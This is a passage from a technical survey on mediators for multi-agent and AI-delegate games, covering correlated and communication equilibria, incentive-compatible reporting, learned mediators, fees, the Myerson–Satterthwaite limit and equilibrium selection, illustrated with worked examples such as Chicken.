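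The best plan therefore puts probability 1/2 on mutual yielding and 1/4 on each of the asymmetric outcomes. Its welfare is 10.5, and Garrido-Merchán confirms with a linear program that no correlated equilibrium does better. A player that hears "straight" knows the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. A player that hears "yield" believes the other will yield with probability 2/3. It expects (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 14/3 from obeying and 2/3 × 7 = 14/3 from going straight. These payoffs are equal, so the constraint binds and the player obeys only because it has nothing to gain by refusing.

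The plan works because a player told to yield can't rule out that the other has been told to go straight. Seeing the other's recommendation removes that uncertainty. If player 1 can read player 2's messages and goes straight whenever player 2 is told to yield, player 1's average payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.75 and player 2's falls from 5.25 to 3.25. If both players can see everything, each pair of strategies the mediator recommends has to be an equilibrium, and the highest combined payoff it can achieve is 9.33.

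Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, make all recommendations public so that a leak cannot change the players' incentives. They also use deterministic recommendations, which are simpler to implement. In a single round of Chicken, these two choices together would limit the welfare of an exact equilibrium to 9.

A designer may also want players to expect more from obeying than from disobeying. Aumann's original plan for this game put equal weight on the three outcomes and gave each player 5 on average. Under that plan, a player that hears "yield" expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from going straight. Each player's average payoff is 0.25 lower than under the best plan, but players always expect to do worse by disobeying.

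### Games with many steps

In negotiations and other long interactions, the mediator can use later advice to give agents a reason to follow earlier advice. Suppose the two players meet twice and both see the result of the first round. The mediator recommends mutual yielding in the first round. If both comply, it uses the best one-round plan in the second. If one goes straight, it recommends that this player yield in the second round and that the other go straight. Obeying in the first round is then worth 6 + 5.25 = 11.25, compared with 7 + 2 = 9 for defying.

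The penalty is an equilibrium of the second round, so the players would carry it out. Welfare over the two rounds is 12 + 10.5 = 22.5. No self-enforcing plan could do better, because 12 is the most any round can yield and players can't be punished later for deviating in the last round.

Computing such plans directly is hard because it requires listing every complete strategy, meaning an instruction for each situation a player might face. A player with 20 such situations and two actions in each has over a million strategies, and two such players have over a trillion combinations.

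Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, avoid the list by adding the mediator to the game as a player. Each turn of the enlarged game has three stages:

1. The player whose turn it is tells the mediator what it has observed, or stays silent.
2. The mediator recommends an action, based on everything it has heard so far.
3. The player takes that action or another one.

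The mediator's payoff is whatever it wants to maximise, such as welfare. Zhang and Sandholm fix every player's strategy as honest reporting followed by obedience, and require that no player could do better with any other strategy. Only the mediator's strategy is left to solve for, so the problem again reduces to a linear program. The program covers honesty as well as obedience because players learn things during a long game that the mediator has to ask about.

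Two simplifications keep the enlarged game small. It can leave out every history in which two players have deviated, because an equilibrium only has to rule out deviations by a single player. It can also leave out messages that contradict what the player said earlier, because the mediator would recognise them as false. The number of histories is then at most roughly the number of positions in the original game times the number of records a player could have of its own observations and moves. If players can withhold information but cannot lie, for example because they must attach proof, the enlarged game is not much bigger than the original.

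How hard it is to compute the best plan depends on the mediator's memory. If the mediator remembers every message from every player, Zhang and Sandholm's method takes polynomial time. If it remembers only its conversation with the player it is now advising, the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which researchers had often used for games of this kind, assumes this limited memory. The problem is also NP-hard if the mediator receives no information, even when each player moves only once.

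A mediator that forgets is weaker than one with full memory but harder to optimise, because it has to coordinate its later advice with earlier advice that it no longer remembers. A team whose members cannot talk to one another has the same difficulty. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that many proposed applications of correlated equilibrium should use a mediator with full memory. The players then have to trust that mediator with everybody's information at once.

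The method can also require a lot of computation even though it runs in polynomial time, because that time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Ten rounds of Chicken have about a million possible endings. In Zhang and Sandholm's experiments, some versions of the calculation ran out of memory on a small Battleship game with 19,116 endings, even with 64 GB available.

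### Learning a mediator instead of solving for one

When a game is too large to write down but can be simulated, designers can train a mediator by reinforcement learning. Ivanov and colleagues trained their delegating mediator alongside the agents it served. It learned what to do for each possible set of members, with their total payoff as its reward. To make agents willing to join, they added two constraints: a member must expect to get at least as much by staying as by leaving, and an outsider at least as much by joining as by staying out. To check these constraints, they trained a second neural network to estimate what an agent would have earned from the other choice. Each constraint had a weight in the mediator's reward, which rose as long as the estimates showed a violation.

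The constraints made a large difference in a three-player public goods game where each contribution costs 1 and returns 2/3 to every player. If all three contribute, each nets 1, but a player that stays out while the mediator contributes for the other two gets 4/3. The mediator can remove this incentive to stay out without withholding all contributions. If it contributes for a pair only three-quarters of the time, the outsider's expected payoff is 1, the same as it would get by joining.

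Ivanov and colleagues' mediator learned nearly this solution by trial and error, contributing for a pair about 77% of the time. The average reward with this constrained mediator was 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for a mediator without the constraints and 0.01 with no mediator. With 25 players, the constrained mediator scored 0.82 and the unconstrained one 0.01.

A second test had a conflict between welfare and participation. The outcome with the highest total payoff gave player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 nothing, although player 2 could get 1 if both defected. The unconstrained mediator learned to pick that outcome, and player 2 almost never joined. The constrained mediator picked it about 40% of the time and otherwise chose mutual cooperation, which gave each player 2. Both players nearly always joined, and welfare was about 4.35, close to 4.5, the maximum possible with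 player 2 still willing to join. The researchers already knew the best plan for these small games, so the results are better evidence about incentives than about how the method scales.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* introduced the Pareto Mediator in 2021, a fixed rule that gives players an incentive to delegate. Every player submits the action it would take by itself and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator works out what each delegating player would get if everyone took the submitted actions. It then chooses new actions for those players that maximise their total payoff while leaving each of them at least as well off. It does not change anyone else's action, and does nothing if fewer than two players delegate.

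In Chicken, this rule can do better than any recommendation. Suppose both players submit "straight" and delegate. Without the mediator they would crash and get 0 each, so the mediator can make both yield, which gives each 6. If one submits "yield" instead, its payoff falls to 2. If it goes straight without delegating, they crash. Delegating is therefore an equilibrium with a welfare of 12. But a player that goes straight without delegating still gets 7 if the other yields, so the rule does not remove the old equilibria.

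With two players, delegating to the Pareto Mediator is never worse than taking the same action without it, but with three or more, not delegating can sometimes be better whatever the others do. The mediator does little harm when its estimates of players' preferences are wrong. In a simulation based on Yelp data, it used predicted ratings to move diners between restaurants but had no information about their private tastes. It still did better than no mediator, even when those tastes mattered more than the ratings. It also did much better than a planner that used the same predictions to assign every diner to a restaurant, because diners could decline the mediator's help.

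Ivanov and colleagues left open the problem of mediators that only recommend actions, and Guresti and colleagues took it up in 2025. Their agents report their types once, and a neural network then returns a complete policy for each agent and is not used again. Training rewards the network for welfare and penalises it for whatever an agent could gain by both lying and disobeying, or by staying out. In a version of Chicken with private types, the network achieved somewhat lower welfare than ordinary reinforcement learning, but agents had several times less to gain by cheating. In a lane-changing game with up to 30 drivers, it usually achieved higher welfare too, perhaps because looking for deviations exposed it to situations that it would otherwise have missed.

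If an agent opts out, the network recommends that the others punish it as severely as possible, even when punishing is not in their interest. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the policies would be written in code and hard to modify in real time. This argument is weaker if the agents can write code themselves.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a mediator with less control, which only decides who moves first. In Chicken, the first mover goes straight and the other yields. If the mediator alternates between them, each averages 4.5, which is fair, but welfare is only 9. In longer games, the mediator tracks what each agent has earned and can let an agent lead again if it led fairly. The method assumes that followers respond only to their immediate payoffs, so it may not suit agents that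 plan ahead.

In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator doesn't start out knowing the payoffs, but learns them by offering payments and watching how the agents adapt. In Chicken, it could pay player 2 to yield and offer player 1 a bonus for also yielding. If player 1 learns to yield for a bonus of 1.2 but not for 0.8, then going straight must be worth between 0.8 and 1.2 more to it than yielding, and further offers narrow the range. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

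The mediator then computes the correlated equilibrium that best meets its objective and uses recommendations and payments to steer the agents towards it. The average payment shrinks slowly towards zero. The proven bound falls in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. The guarantee also assumes that each agent learns to do nearly as well as its best fixed strategy would have done, so it would not cover an agent that turned down bonuses to mislead the mediator.

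### What an approximate equilibrium leaves exposed

Learned mediators, and mediators that work from estimated payoffs, usually reach only an approximate equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Even when ε is small, the other players can lose far more than ε from a deviation, because the bound applies only to the deviating player's gain.

Suppose the mediator in Chicken uses the best plan, but player 1 actually gets 7.1 when it goes straight and the other yields. Player 1 now does slightly better by always going straight, which raises its average payoff from 5.275 to 5.325, so the plan is an ε-equilibrium with ε equal to 0.05. If player 1 does this, player 2's average payoff drops from 5.25 to 1.5, because the players never both yield and sometimes crash. A delegate that plays the game a million times would gain 0.05 on average each time, so finding such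 a deviation once can be worth a lot of effort.

Approximate equilibria can also collapse. Garrido-Merchán warns that they may be far from every exact equilibrium and have very different payoffs. For example, two agents might play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the discussion of delegation, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. The mediator advises both to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect from then on. An agent can gain only by defecting in the last round, which adds 1 to its total payoff, or 0.01 per round. Yet in every exact equilibrium the agents defect throughout and average 1 instead of 2. If both agents notice the gain in round 100, they will both defect there. Cooperating in round 99 then brings no later reward, so they will defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every round before it.

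Small errors in estimated payoffs add up over a long game. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that if the mediator's estimate of each action's value is off by at most ε, its estimate of what a player could gain by deviating may be off by up to 2ε times that player's number of decision points. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and a player has 20 decision points, that player could gain as much as 0.4 by deviating from a plan that seemed to offer no such gain. This is the worst case, but a capable agent would look for it.

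Guresti and colleagues define ε as an average over types, so an ε of 0.1 would allow an agent to gain 10 by deviating for one combination of types in a hundred. Outside their simplest games, they estimate ε by training agents to deviate, so an agent that searches better could find a larger gain.

Some tests miss profitable deviations because they don't include them. A test limited to fixed gestures would find no problem with the rock-paper-scissors plan described earlier, which assigns both players the same gesture. But if a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, Garrido-Merchán calculates that a player that answers "rock" with paper, and otherwise obeys, gains 1/3 per round on average. A player that always chooses the gesture that beats its recommendation wins every round. Many common learning algorithms guarantee only that no fixed alternative would have done better. Agents that use them can settle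 into such a pattern and appear stable until one of them starts using its recommendation to predict the other's move.

For a one-shot game, the designer can protect the plan against errors in the estimated payoffs by requiring obedience to be better than disobedience by a margin, rather than just no worse. If each estimated payoff is off by at most 0.1, the comparison between two actions is off by at most 0.2, so a margin of 0.2 is enough. In Chicken, this margin lowers the probability of mutual yielding from 50% to about 43%, and welfare from 10.5 to about 10.29. A margin does not help in the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because no plan that includes any cooperation satisfies the obedience condition even without one. To get cooperation there, the mediator needs another power, such as acting for the players or paying them.

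## Getting honest reports of private information

A mediator that does not know the payoffs has to ask the players, which gives them a new way to cheat, by lying. Suppose each principal in the format game values its favourite format at either 9 (a strong preference) or 5 (a weak preference). Both types value the other format at 3, and a mismatch still gives both principals −2. Each principal is equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the other, and only that principal knows its type.

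The best rule favours the strong principal when the two differ and tosses a coin when they are the same type. Welfare is 9 + 3 = 12 if at least one principal is strong and 5 + 3 = 8 if both are weak. Both are weak a quarter of the time, so the average is 11. A coin toss that ignored the types would average 10.

A weak principal can do better under this rule by exaggerating:

| | Other reports strong | Other reports weak | Average |
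|---|---|---|---|
| Weak principal reports weak | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Weak principal reports strong | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

A principal gains 1 from the lie, whatever the other principal reports. Both principals will therefore claim to be strong every time, so the mediator will always toss a coin and welfare will fall back to 10.

### Lying, disobeying, and doing both

To rule out such lies, the designer has to extend the obedience condition. Let σ(a | t) be the probability that the mediator recommends the combination of actions a after receiving the reports t, and let p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) be the probability that player i, whose own type is tᵢ, assigns to the other players' types. The plan σ is a communication equilibrium if

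Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) σ(a | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) σ(a | rᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(δᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, t),

where both sums run over every t₋ᵢ and every a. The inequality must hold for every player i, every true type tᵢ, every possible report rᵢ, and every function δᵢ that turns a recommendation into an action. The left side is what the player expects from honesty and obedience. On the right, the player reports rᵢ and responds to each recommendation aᵢ with δᵢ(aᵢ). The payoff on the right still depends on the true type, because a lie changes what the mediator does but not what the player wants.

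The inequality reduces to the obedience condition when rᵢ equals tᵢ, and to the truthfulness condition when δᵢ leaves every recommendation unchanged. It also covers players that misreport and then disobey, and a rule that satisfies both conditions can still fail in these cases.

Suppose two agents share a computer, and agent 2 reports whether its job is large. If it reports a large job, the mediator tells agent 1 to leave the machine and agent 2 to rent extra storage. Otherwise, the mediator tells them to share. If agent 2's job is actually small, sharing is worth 2 to it, having the machine to itself is worth 3, and renting storage it does not need costs 2. It gets 2 if it tells the truth and obeys, 3 − 2 = 1 if it lies and obeys, and 2 − 2 = 0 if it tells the truth but rents storage anyway. It gains only by both lying and disobeying, because if it claims a large job and then skips the storage,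 it gets 3.

The inequalities are linear in σ, so the designer can again find the best plan with a linear program. In *Interacting mechanisms*, Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) trace this result to Myerson's 1982 paper. Written out directly, the program needs a trillion inequalities for a player with ten types and ten actions, because there are 100 pairs of true and reported types and ten billion ways to disobey after each. The designer can reduce the count to 10,100 by adding variables for the most the player could get after each recommendation.

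Players can also reach a communication equilibrium by learning. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) defines a measure of how much a player would have gained, over many rounds, from the best combination of lying and disobeying. If every player learns in a way that drives this measure towards zero, play converges to a communication equilibrium.

The inequality applies to one player at a time. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) extends it to groups of up to k players that share their types, agree on their lies and coordinate their later actions. The inequality also assumes that a delegate knows its principal's type, but a principal may have reasons to mislead its delegate.

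### Why it is enough to consider honest rules

The revelation principle says that a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of haggling or deliberately vague messages, cannot do better than the best honest rule. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives a short proof, which starts with any procedure and any equilibrium of it, including one in which players lie and disobey. A new mediator asks all players for their true types and works out what each would have said in that equilibrium. It then runs the old procedure on those messages, works out what each player would have done with the result, and recommends that action. If a player could gain by lying to the new mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the old procedure, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

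In the format game, both principals claim to be strong if the rule favours strong principals. A mediator that ignores the reports and tosses a coin gives the same result, and neither principal gains by lying to it.

Because of the revelation principle, a proof about honest rules covers every other procedure too. Suppose a rule always matches the formats and uses no payments. Let x₁(r) be the probability, from principal 1's point of view, that the mediator picks principal 1's favourite format after principal 1 reports r. If that format is worth v to principal 1, its expected payoff is

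v × x₁(r) + 3 × (1 − x₁(r)) = 3 + (v − 3) × x₁(r).

Since v is either 9 or 5, both types want x₁(r) to be high. If one report made it higher, principals of the other type would lie. A rule that gets honest reports must therefore give both reports the same probability, x₁. Principal 1's payoff is 3 + 6x₁ when it is strong and 3 + 2x₁ when it is weak, so it averages 3 + 4x₁. By the same argument, principal 2's payoff averages 3 + 4x₂. The mediator always picks exactly one of the two formats, so x₁ + x₂ = 1, and welfare averages 6 + 4 = 10.

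The mediator could also discourage exaggeration by spoiling some outcomes. Suppose that when both principals claim to be strong, a third of the time it tells both to use their own favourites, so the formats clash. A weak principal that lies then averages 3.5, the same as if it were honest. A principal told to use its own favourite still expects a match 80% of the time, so it will obey. But the clashes reduce welfare to about 9.67, which is worse than the coin toss. No rule that uses clashes can exceed 10 with these payoffs. Clashes would become worthwhile if a strong principal valued its favourite at more than 11, because identifying the strong principals would then matter more.

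The revelation principle assumes, as Forges and colleagues mention, that communication requires no resources and that whoever runs the procedure can commit to its decisions. The first assumption is hard to meet when AI agents negotiate a complicated contract, because a complete report would have to include the principal's value for every possible version of it. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, add that there must be a single designer, that the setting must be static, and that the designer must be able to pick which equilibrium the players use. The principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. For instance, there is always an equilibrium in which the players ignore a recommending mediator's advice and send it meaningless reports.

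The assumption of a single designer may fail if rival platforms each run their own mediator. When several mediators compete for the same agents, what an agent wants to tell one of them can depend on what the others have offered, and the revelation principle can fail. Forges and colleagues show that mediators may have no stable set of rules even if each has its own agents. In one of their examples, two mediators each advise one agent and want that agent to act. Agent 1 is willing to act only if agent 2 stays idle, while agent 2 is willing only if agent 1 acts. If mediator 2 gets agent 2 to act, agent 1 refuses, and agent 2 then refuses too. Agent 1 becomes willing again, and the cycle restarts. Whatever rules the two mediators choose, at least one of them could do better by changing its own.

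### When the mediator can check types

If the mediator can verify types, it can drop the truthfulness condition and keep only obedience. A plan that satisfies obedience for every type is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The mediator in this definition is effectively omniscient and may also know facts that no player knows. Every communication equilibrium is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium because, as *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) points out, an omniscient mediator can always copy one that has to ask the players for their information.

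A mediator might also not ask players for their types. *The power of mediators* (2025) describes one that gives each player a list of recommendations, one for each type the player might have, without learning which type it is. In the format game, the highest possible welfare is 11 if the mediator can check types, and 10 if it has to rely on reports or doesn't ask.

The mediator does not have to check every report to reach 11. Suppose it checks some claims to be strong and, when it catches a principal lying, chooses the other principal's favourite format. A weak principal that lies then gets 3 if caught and an average of 4.5 otherwise, so checking two-thirds of the claims is enough to deter it. If the mediator is willing to punish a lie with a mismatch, which gives the liar −2, it only has to check about one claim in six. A mismatch would hurt the honest principal too, but if the threat deters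 lying, the mediator never carries it out. Agents that can prove facts about themselves may not need an inspector, and could disclose those facts on condition that others do the same.

Dai and Merotto compare a mediator that can check players' types, meaning their private information, with one that must rely on players' reports. In the games they study, each player chooses a number, such as a price, and wants to choose a higher one when it expects the others to. Payoffs are quadratic, types are independent, and the mediator cannot use payments. Dai and Merotto prove that the best plan with reported types gives the players a lower total payoff than the best plan with checked types, except when sharing no information would be best even for a mediator that knew every type.

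Without money, the mediator has to reward honesty with information. The other players may act less favourably towards a player who reports one type than towards a player who reports another. The mediator can compensate the player who makes the less favourable report by telling it more about what the others will do. Full disclosure never works in these games, because players get the same information whatever they report and are free to say whatever influences the others most.

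Sometimes the information a mediator can offer is not enough to outweigh an agent's gain from lying. Suppose competing firms set prices and each privately knows its cost. A firm with high costs wants to charge more. If the mediator's advice is informative and firms are willing to follow it, firms that report high costs must on average face higher prices from their rivals. But low-cost firms gain the most from high rival prices, because they earn more on each customer who switches to them. They would therefore claim to have high costs. Dai and Merotto prove that in this case the mediator cannot convey anything useful, whatever the distribution of costs.

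The result changes if each firm's private information is about demand for its own product. Firms with high demand want to charge more and also gain more from high rival prices, so the two incentives no longer conflict. As long as prices stay above cost, communication can work if and only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. In Dai and Merotto's construction, each firm reports whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. When every report is low, the mediator sometimes announces this. A firm that reports low demand faces lower rival prices on average but sometimes learns something useful about those prices. A firm that reports high demand learns nothing extra.

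In other cases, sharing information would be valuable but firms will not report it truthfully. In one example, the private information is a product's quality, which raises both what customers will pay and what the product costs to make. For two moderately competing firms, Dai and Merotto's formula implies that this problem arises when between about 9% and 33% of quality's effect falls on demand and the rest on cost.

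These firms could solve the problem by agreeing earlier to share their data. Dai and Merotto find that if players decide whether to give the mediator access to their data before they learn their types, they can achieve the same total payoff as when the mediator can check their types. A player that refuses gets no information from the mediator. For AI agents, this might mean connecting the mediator to a company's records when the company signs up, instead of questioning its delegate when a dispute arises.

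### A fee that restores honesty

Whether the participation condition holds also depends on whether principals know their types when they decide to join. Suppose the principals in the format game will toss a coin if either declines the mediator's help, so a weak principal expects 4 from staying out and a strong one expects 6. If the mediator can check types and favours strong principals, a principal that does not yet know its type expects 5.5 from joining and 5 from staying out, so it will join. A principal that knows it is weak expects 3.5 from joining and 4 from staying out, so it will refuse.

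A fee can secure both honesty and participation without any checks. Suppose a principal that reports "strong" must pay the other principal a fee f. A weak principal gains 1 before the fee by claiming to be strong, so it will be honest if f is at least 1. A strong principal gets 7.5 before the fee by reporting honestly and 4.5 by claiming to be weak, so it will be honest if f is at most 3. Any fee between 1 and 3 therefore makes honesty optimal for both types. The fee only transfers money between the principals, so welfare is 11.

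If the fee is 2, a weak principal expects 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, because half the time the other principal is strong and pays it 2. A strong principal expects 7.5 − 2 + 1 = 6.5. Each type expects 0.5 more than it would get from the coin toss, so both are willing to join even if they already know their types. In effect, a strong principal buys the choice of format from a weak one. When both are strong, the two fees cancel out.

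This fee is unusually robust because it does not depend on the common prior. Before the fee, a weak principal gains exactly 1 by overstating its preference and a strong principal loses exactly 3 by understating its preference, whether the other principal reports strong or weak. The principals could therefore disagree completely about how likely each type is and still find it best to be honest. But the designer must know the possible values of each format to set the fee. The principals must also value money equally, and someone must be able to collect from a principal that changes its mind about paying.

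### A limit on every mediator

Payments cannot always remove the conflict between efficiency, honesty and participation. Myerson illustrates this with a seller and a buyer bargaining over a single object. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer. The four combinations of values are equally likely, and each trader knows only its own value. Both can gain from trade unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20.

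Asking for both values and setting the price halfway between them whenever trade would help can give the seller a reason to lie. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of 0 that reports it truthfully will sell for 10 or 50 with equal chance, for an average profit of 30. If the seller claims a value of 80 instead, it will sell for 90 half the time and otherwise not sell, for an average profit of 45.

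To encourage honesty, the mediator has to make it less attractive for traders to claim to be reluctant. When a reluctant trader (a seller at 80 or a buyer at 20) meets an eager one (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100), the best the mediator can do is set the price at the reluctant trader's value and let the trade go ahead only five-sixths of the time. Two eager traders always trade at 50. A seller with a value of 0 then has an expected gain of 33.33 whether it lies or not. Under this scheme, the mediator blocks a beneficial trade one time in twelve.

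The plan also requires the traders to report separately. If the seller learned that the buyer had already reported a value of 100, it would expect about 67 from claiming to be reluctant and only 50 from being honest.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, published in 1983, generalises this result. It assumes the following:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over one item, and each knows only its own value for it.
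- The two values are independent. Each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral and measure their gains in money.
- Either side can refuse to take part after learning its own value.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the item always ends up with whoever values it more. The theorem covers both delegating and recommending mediators because it limits the possible outcomes, however the parties reach them.

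To get honest reports and still make every efficient trade, the mediator would have to put in money of its own. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at somewhere between 0 and 1. The mediator could have the item change hands whenever the buyer's value is higher, charge the buyer the seller's reported value, and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Both would be honest, because neither side's report would affect its own price. But each side would receive the entire gain from the trade, and the mediator would have to cover the gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Other payment schemes do not avoid this loss, because any honest rule that always trades efficiently must give a trader with a given value the same expected payoff as this one, apart from a fixed amount. If the mediator lowered that amount, the least eager traders, who expect no gain under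 this rule, would leave.

If both values are equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the necessary subsidy averages 1/6 per pair of traders. Without a subsidy, the best procedure allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and it achieves about 84% of the possible gains.

The theorem applies to the format game if one format is already the default. Suppose the principals will use L unless both agree to switch, and the strength of each principal's preference can vary continuously over the same range. Principal 1, which prefers L, in effect owns the choice of format, and principal 2 would have to buy it. A mediator without a subsidy then cannot always select the format with the greater total value.

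This conclusion depends on the range of types and on the fallback. With only the two types from before, the mediator could offer a switch to S at a price of 4. A strong principal 2 would gain 6 from the switch and a weak principal 1 would lose 2, so those types would accept and the others would refuse, which is the efficient outcome. If the fallback is a fair coin toss, efficient trade is possible even with continuous types, because the principals start out as equal owners of the choice. A designer may therefore be able to improve the result by changing the fallback.

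### Many players with little influence

This inefficiency shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers because each trader has less effect on the price. Kearns and colleagues similarly design their mediators for large games to limit how much one player's report can change the advice to the others.

They make this precise with joint differential privacy, which adapts a standard definition from data protection. Let M(r)₋ᵢ be the recommendations that everyone except player i receives when the reports are r. The mediator is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every player i, every pair of reports rᵢ and rᵢ′, every set of reports r₋ᵢ from the others, and every set B of possible recommendations to the others,

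P[M(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)₋ᵢ ∈ B] ≤ e^ε × P[M(rᵢ′, r₋ᵢ)₋ᵢ ∈ B] + δ.

When ε and δ are close to zero, changing player i's report barely changes the probability of any set of recommendations to the other players. Player i's own recommendation can still depend heavily on that report, as it must to be useful. Ordinary differential privacy would limit this dependence as well.

Suppose the mediator also computes an η-approximate Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the reports, and fails to do so with probability at most β. If payoffs lie between 0 and U, then no player can gain more than

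η′ = η + U × (ε + δ + β)

by opting out, lying, disobeying, or any combination of these. The proof adds up what a player could gain in each way. If the mediator succeeds, following its advice is within η of the best response to what the others do. By changing its report, the player can change the others' behaviour only slightly, which is worth at most about U × (ε + δ). If the mediator fails, which it does with probability at most β, the player could gain at most U. With payoffs between 0 and 1, for example, values of 0.02 for η, 0.03 for ε, 0.01 for β and a negligible δ would limit the gain from cheating to 0.06.

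The bound contains no probabilities of types, so neither the players nor the mediator needs a common prior. This is a major advantage for AI agents from different developers, which may have no shared history on which to base a prior.

The mediator of Kearns and colleagues advises drivers on which roads to take by simulating them switching one at a time to better routes until few of them want to switch again. It bases each simulated choice on a count of the drivers on each road, with random noise added to hide any one driver's effect. A modest amount of noise is enough because a single driver hardly affects the others' travel times, so no driver needs to switch often.

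If the mediator cannot verify types, it has to compute a Nash equilibrium, not just a correlated one. Joint differential privacy limits how much a player's lie changes the other players' recommendations, but not how much the liar's own recommendation reveals about those recommendations. In a correlated equilibrium, a player could therefore lie to get a more revealing recommendation and exploit what it learns. In the Nash equilibria that Kearns and colleagues compute, players do not randomise, so no player could gain much even by knowing exactly what the others will do.

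*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and a few totals, such as the number of buyers and sellers of each stock. The mediator can also select an equilibrium that comes close to maximising a chosen objective, provided the objective is linear in the players' actions, whereas the earlier mediators might settle on a poor equilibrium. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of totals, so the method is practical only when there are few of them.

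The guarantees improve slowly as more players join. With n players, the bound on how much a player can gain by cheating shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/4) in Kearns and colleagues' result and 1/n^(1/3) in Cummings and colleagues' result. Halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as many players in the first case and 8 times as many in the second.

With two players, the approach fails for a more basic reason. If a mediator matches formats and uses principal 1's report, that report must change what the mediator tells principal 2. Under the rule that favours strong principals, without a fee, a principal 2 that reports "weak" hears S half the time when principal 1 is also weak, and never when principal 1 is strong. The privacy condition then requires δ to be at least 1/2. Payoffs in this game span 11, so the bound limits the gain from lying only to 5.5, when the actual gain is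 1.

Making the mediator more private would also remove most of its value. Suppose each principal's report can change the chance of getting its favourite format by at most 5 percentage points. A weak principal can then gain at most 0.1 by lying, but welfare can be at most 10.1. In a large game, the mediator can respond to thousands of reports together while barely responding to any one of them. With two principals, each report is half of the mediator's information, so the designer must rely on fees or checks instead.

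## Choosing one equilibrium among many

Many different plans can meet every condition discussed so far. In the format game, L, S and any coin toss between them, fair or biased, are all self-enforcing. The linear program that computes a plan is useful only once someone has chosen what it should maximise, and different objectives favour different principals.

### Reasonable rules disagree

Clifton illustrates the difficulty with an asymmetric game of Chicken in which player 1 can guarantee itself −1.5 and player 2 can guarantee itself −1. Those are their payoffs from yielding to a player that goes straight. Suppose the rest of the game looks like this:

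| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 0, 0 | −1.5, 1 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 4.5, −1 | −7.5, −2 |

The game has one equilibrium in which only player 1 goes straight and another in which only player 2 does. Any lottery between the two is self-enforcing, so the remaining question is how often each player should get its way. Clifton describes taking equal turns as intuitively fair, but other standard rules lead to different splits. One maximises the sum of the payoffs. Another maximises the Nash product, which multiplies the players' gains over what they would get without a deal, here (u₁ + 1.5) × (u₂ + 1). A third equalises those gains.

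| Rule | How often player 1 goes straight | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | Always | 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Highest Nash product | Half the time | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fair coin | Half the time | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Equal gains | A quarter of the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximizing the sum of payoffs creates the most value, but it leaves player 2 with no more than it could guarantee itself. The outcome it selects also depends on the units. A player's payoffs normally describe only its own preferences, and multiplying them all by 4 doesn't change those preferences. But if we do this for player 2, the highest sum requires player 2 always to go straight. The equal-gains rule also selects a different outcome, in which player 1 goes straight 57% of the time. Maximizing the Nash product still divides the turns evenly.

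The Nash product has a different weakness. Someone has to decide what payoffs the players would get without a deal, which Clifton and Riché call the disagreement utilities in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*. If the players would crash without a deal, player 1 would have far more to lose and would go straight only a quarter of the time under the Nash product. A player can therefore improve its share by making failure worse for the other side.

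Much of the conflict disappears if the players can pay each other in a currency they value equally. Player 1 could always go straight and pay player 2 a fee of 3, which would leave player 1 with 1.5 and player 2 with 2. This maximizes welfare and gives each player 3 more than its guarantee, and no other fee gives a higher Nash product. Without payments, the designer has to trade off total value against how it is distributed.

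Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when designers train their agents on conflicting standards. In their asymmetric game, the outcome worth (4, 1) has the highest total payoff, (2, 2) gives the worse-off player the most, and a fair coin toss between the two has the highest Nash product if a failure to match is worth nothing. Conflicting standards can still agree on rejecting some outcomes. No impartial standard, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would pick (1, 11) over (15, 10).

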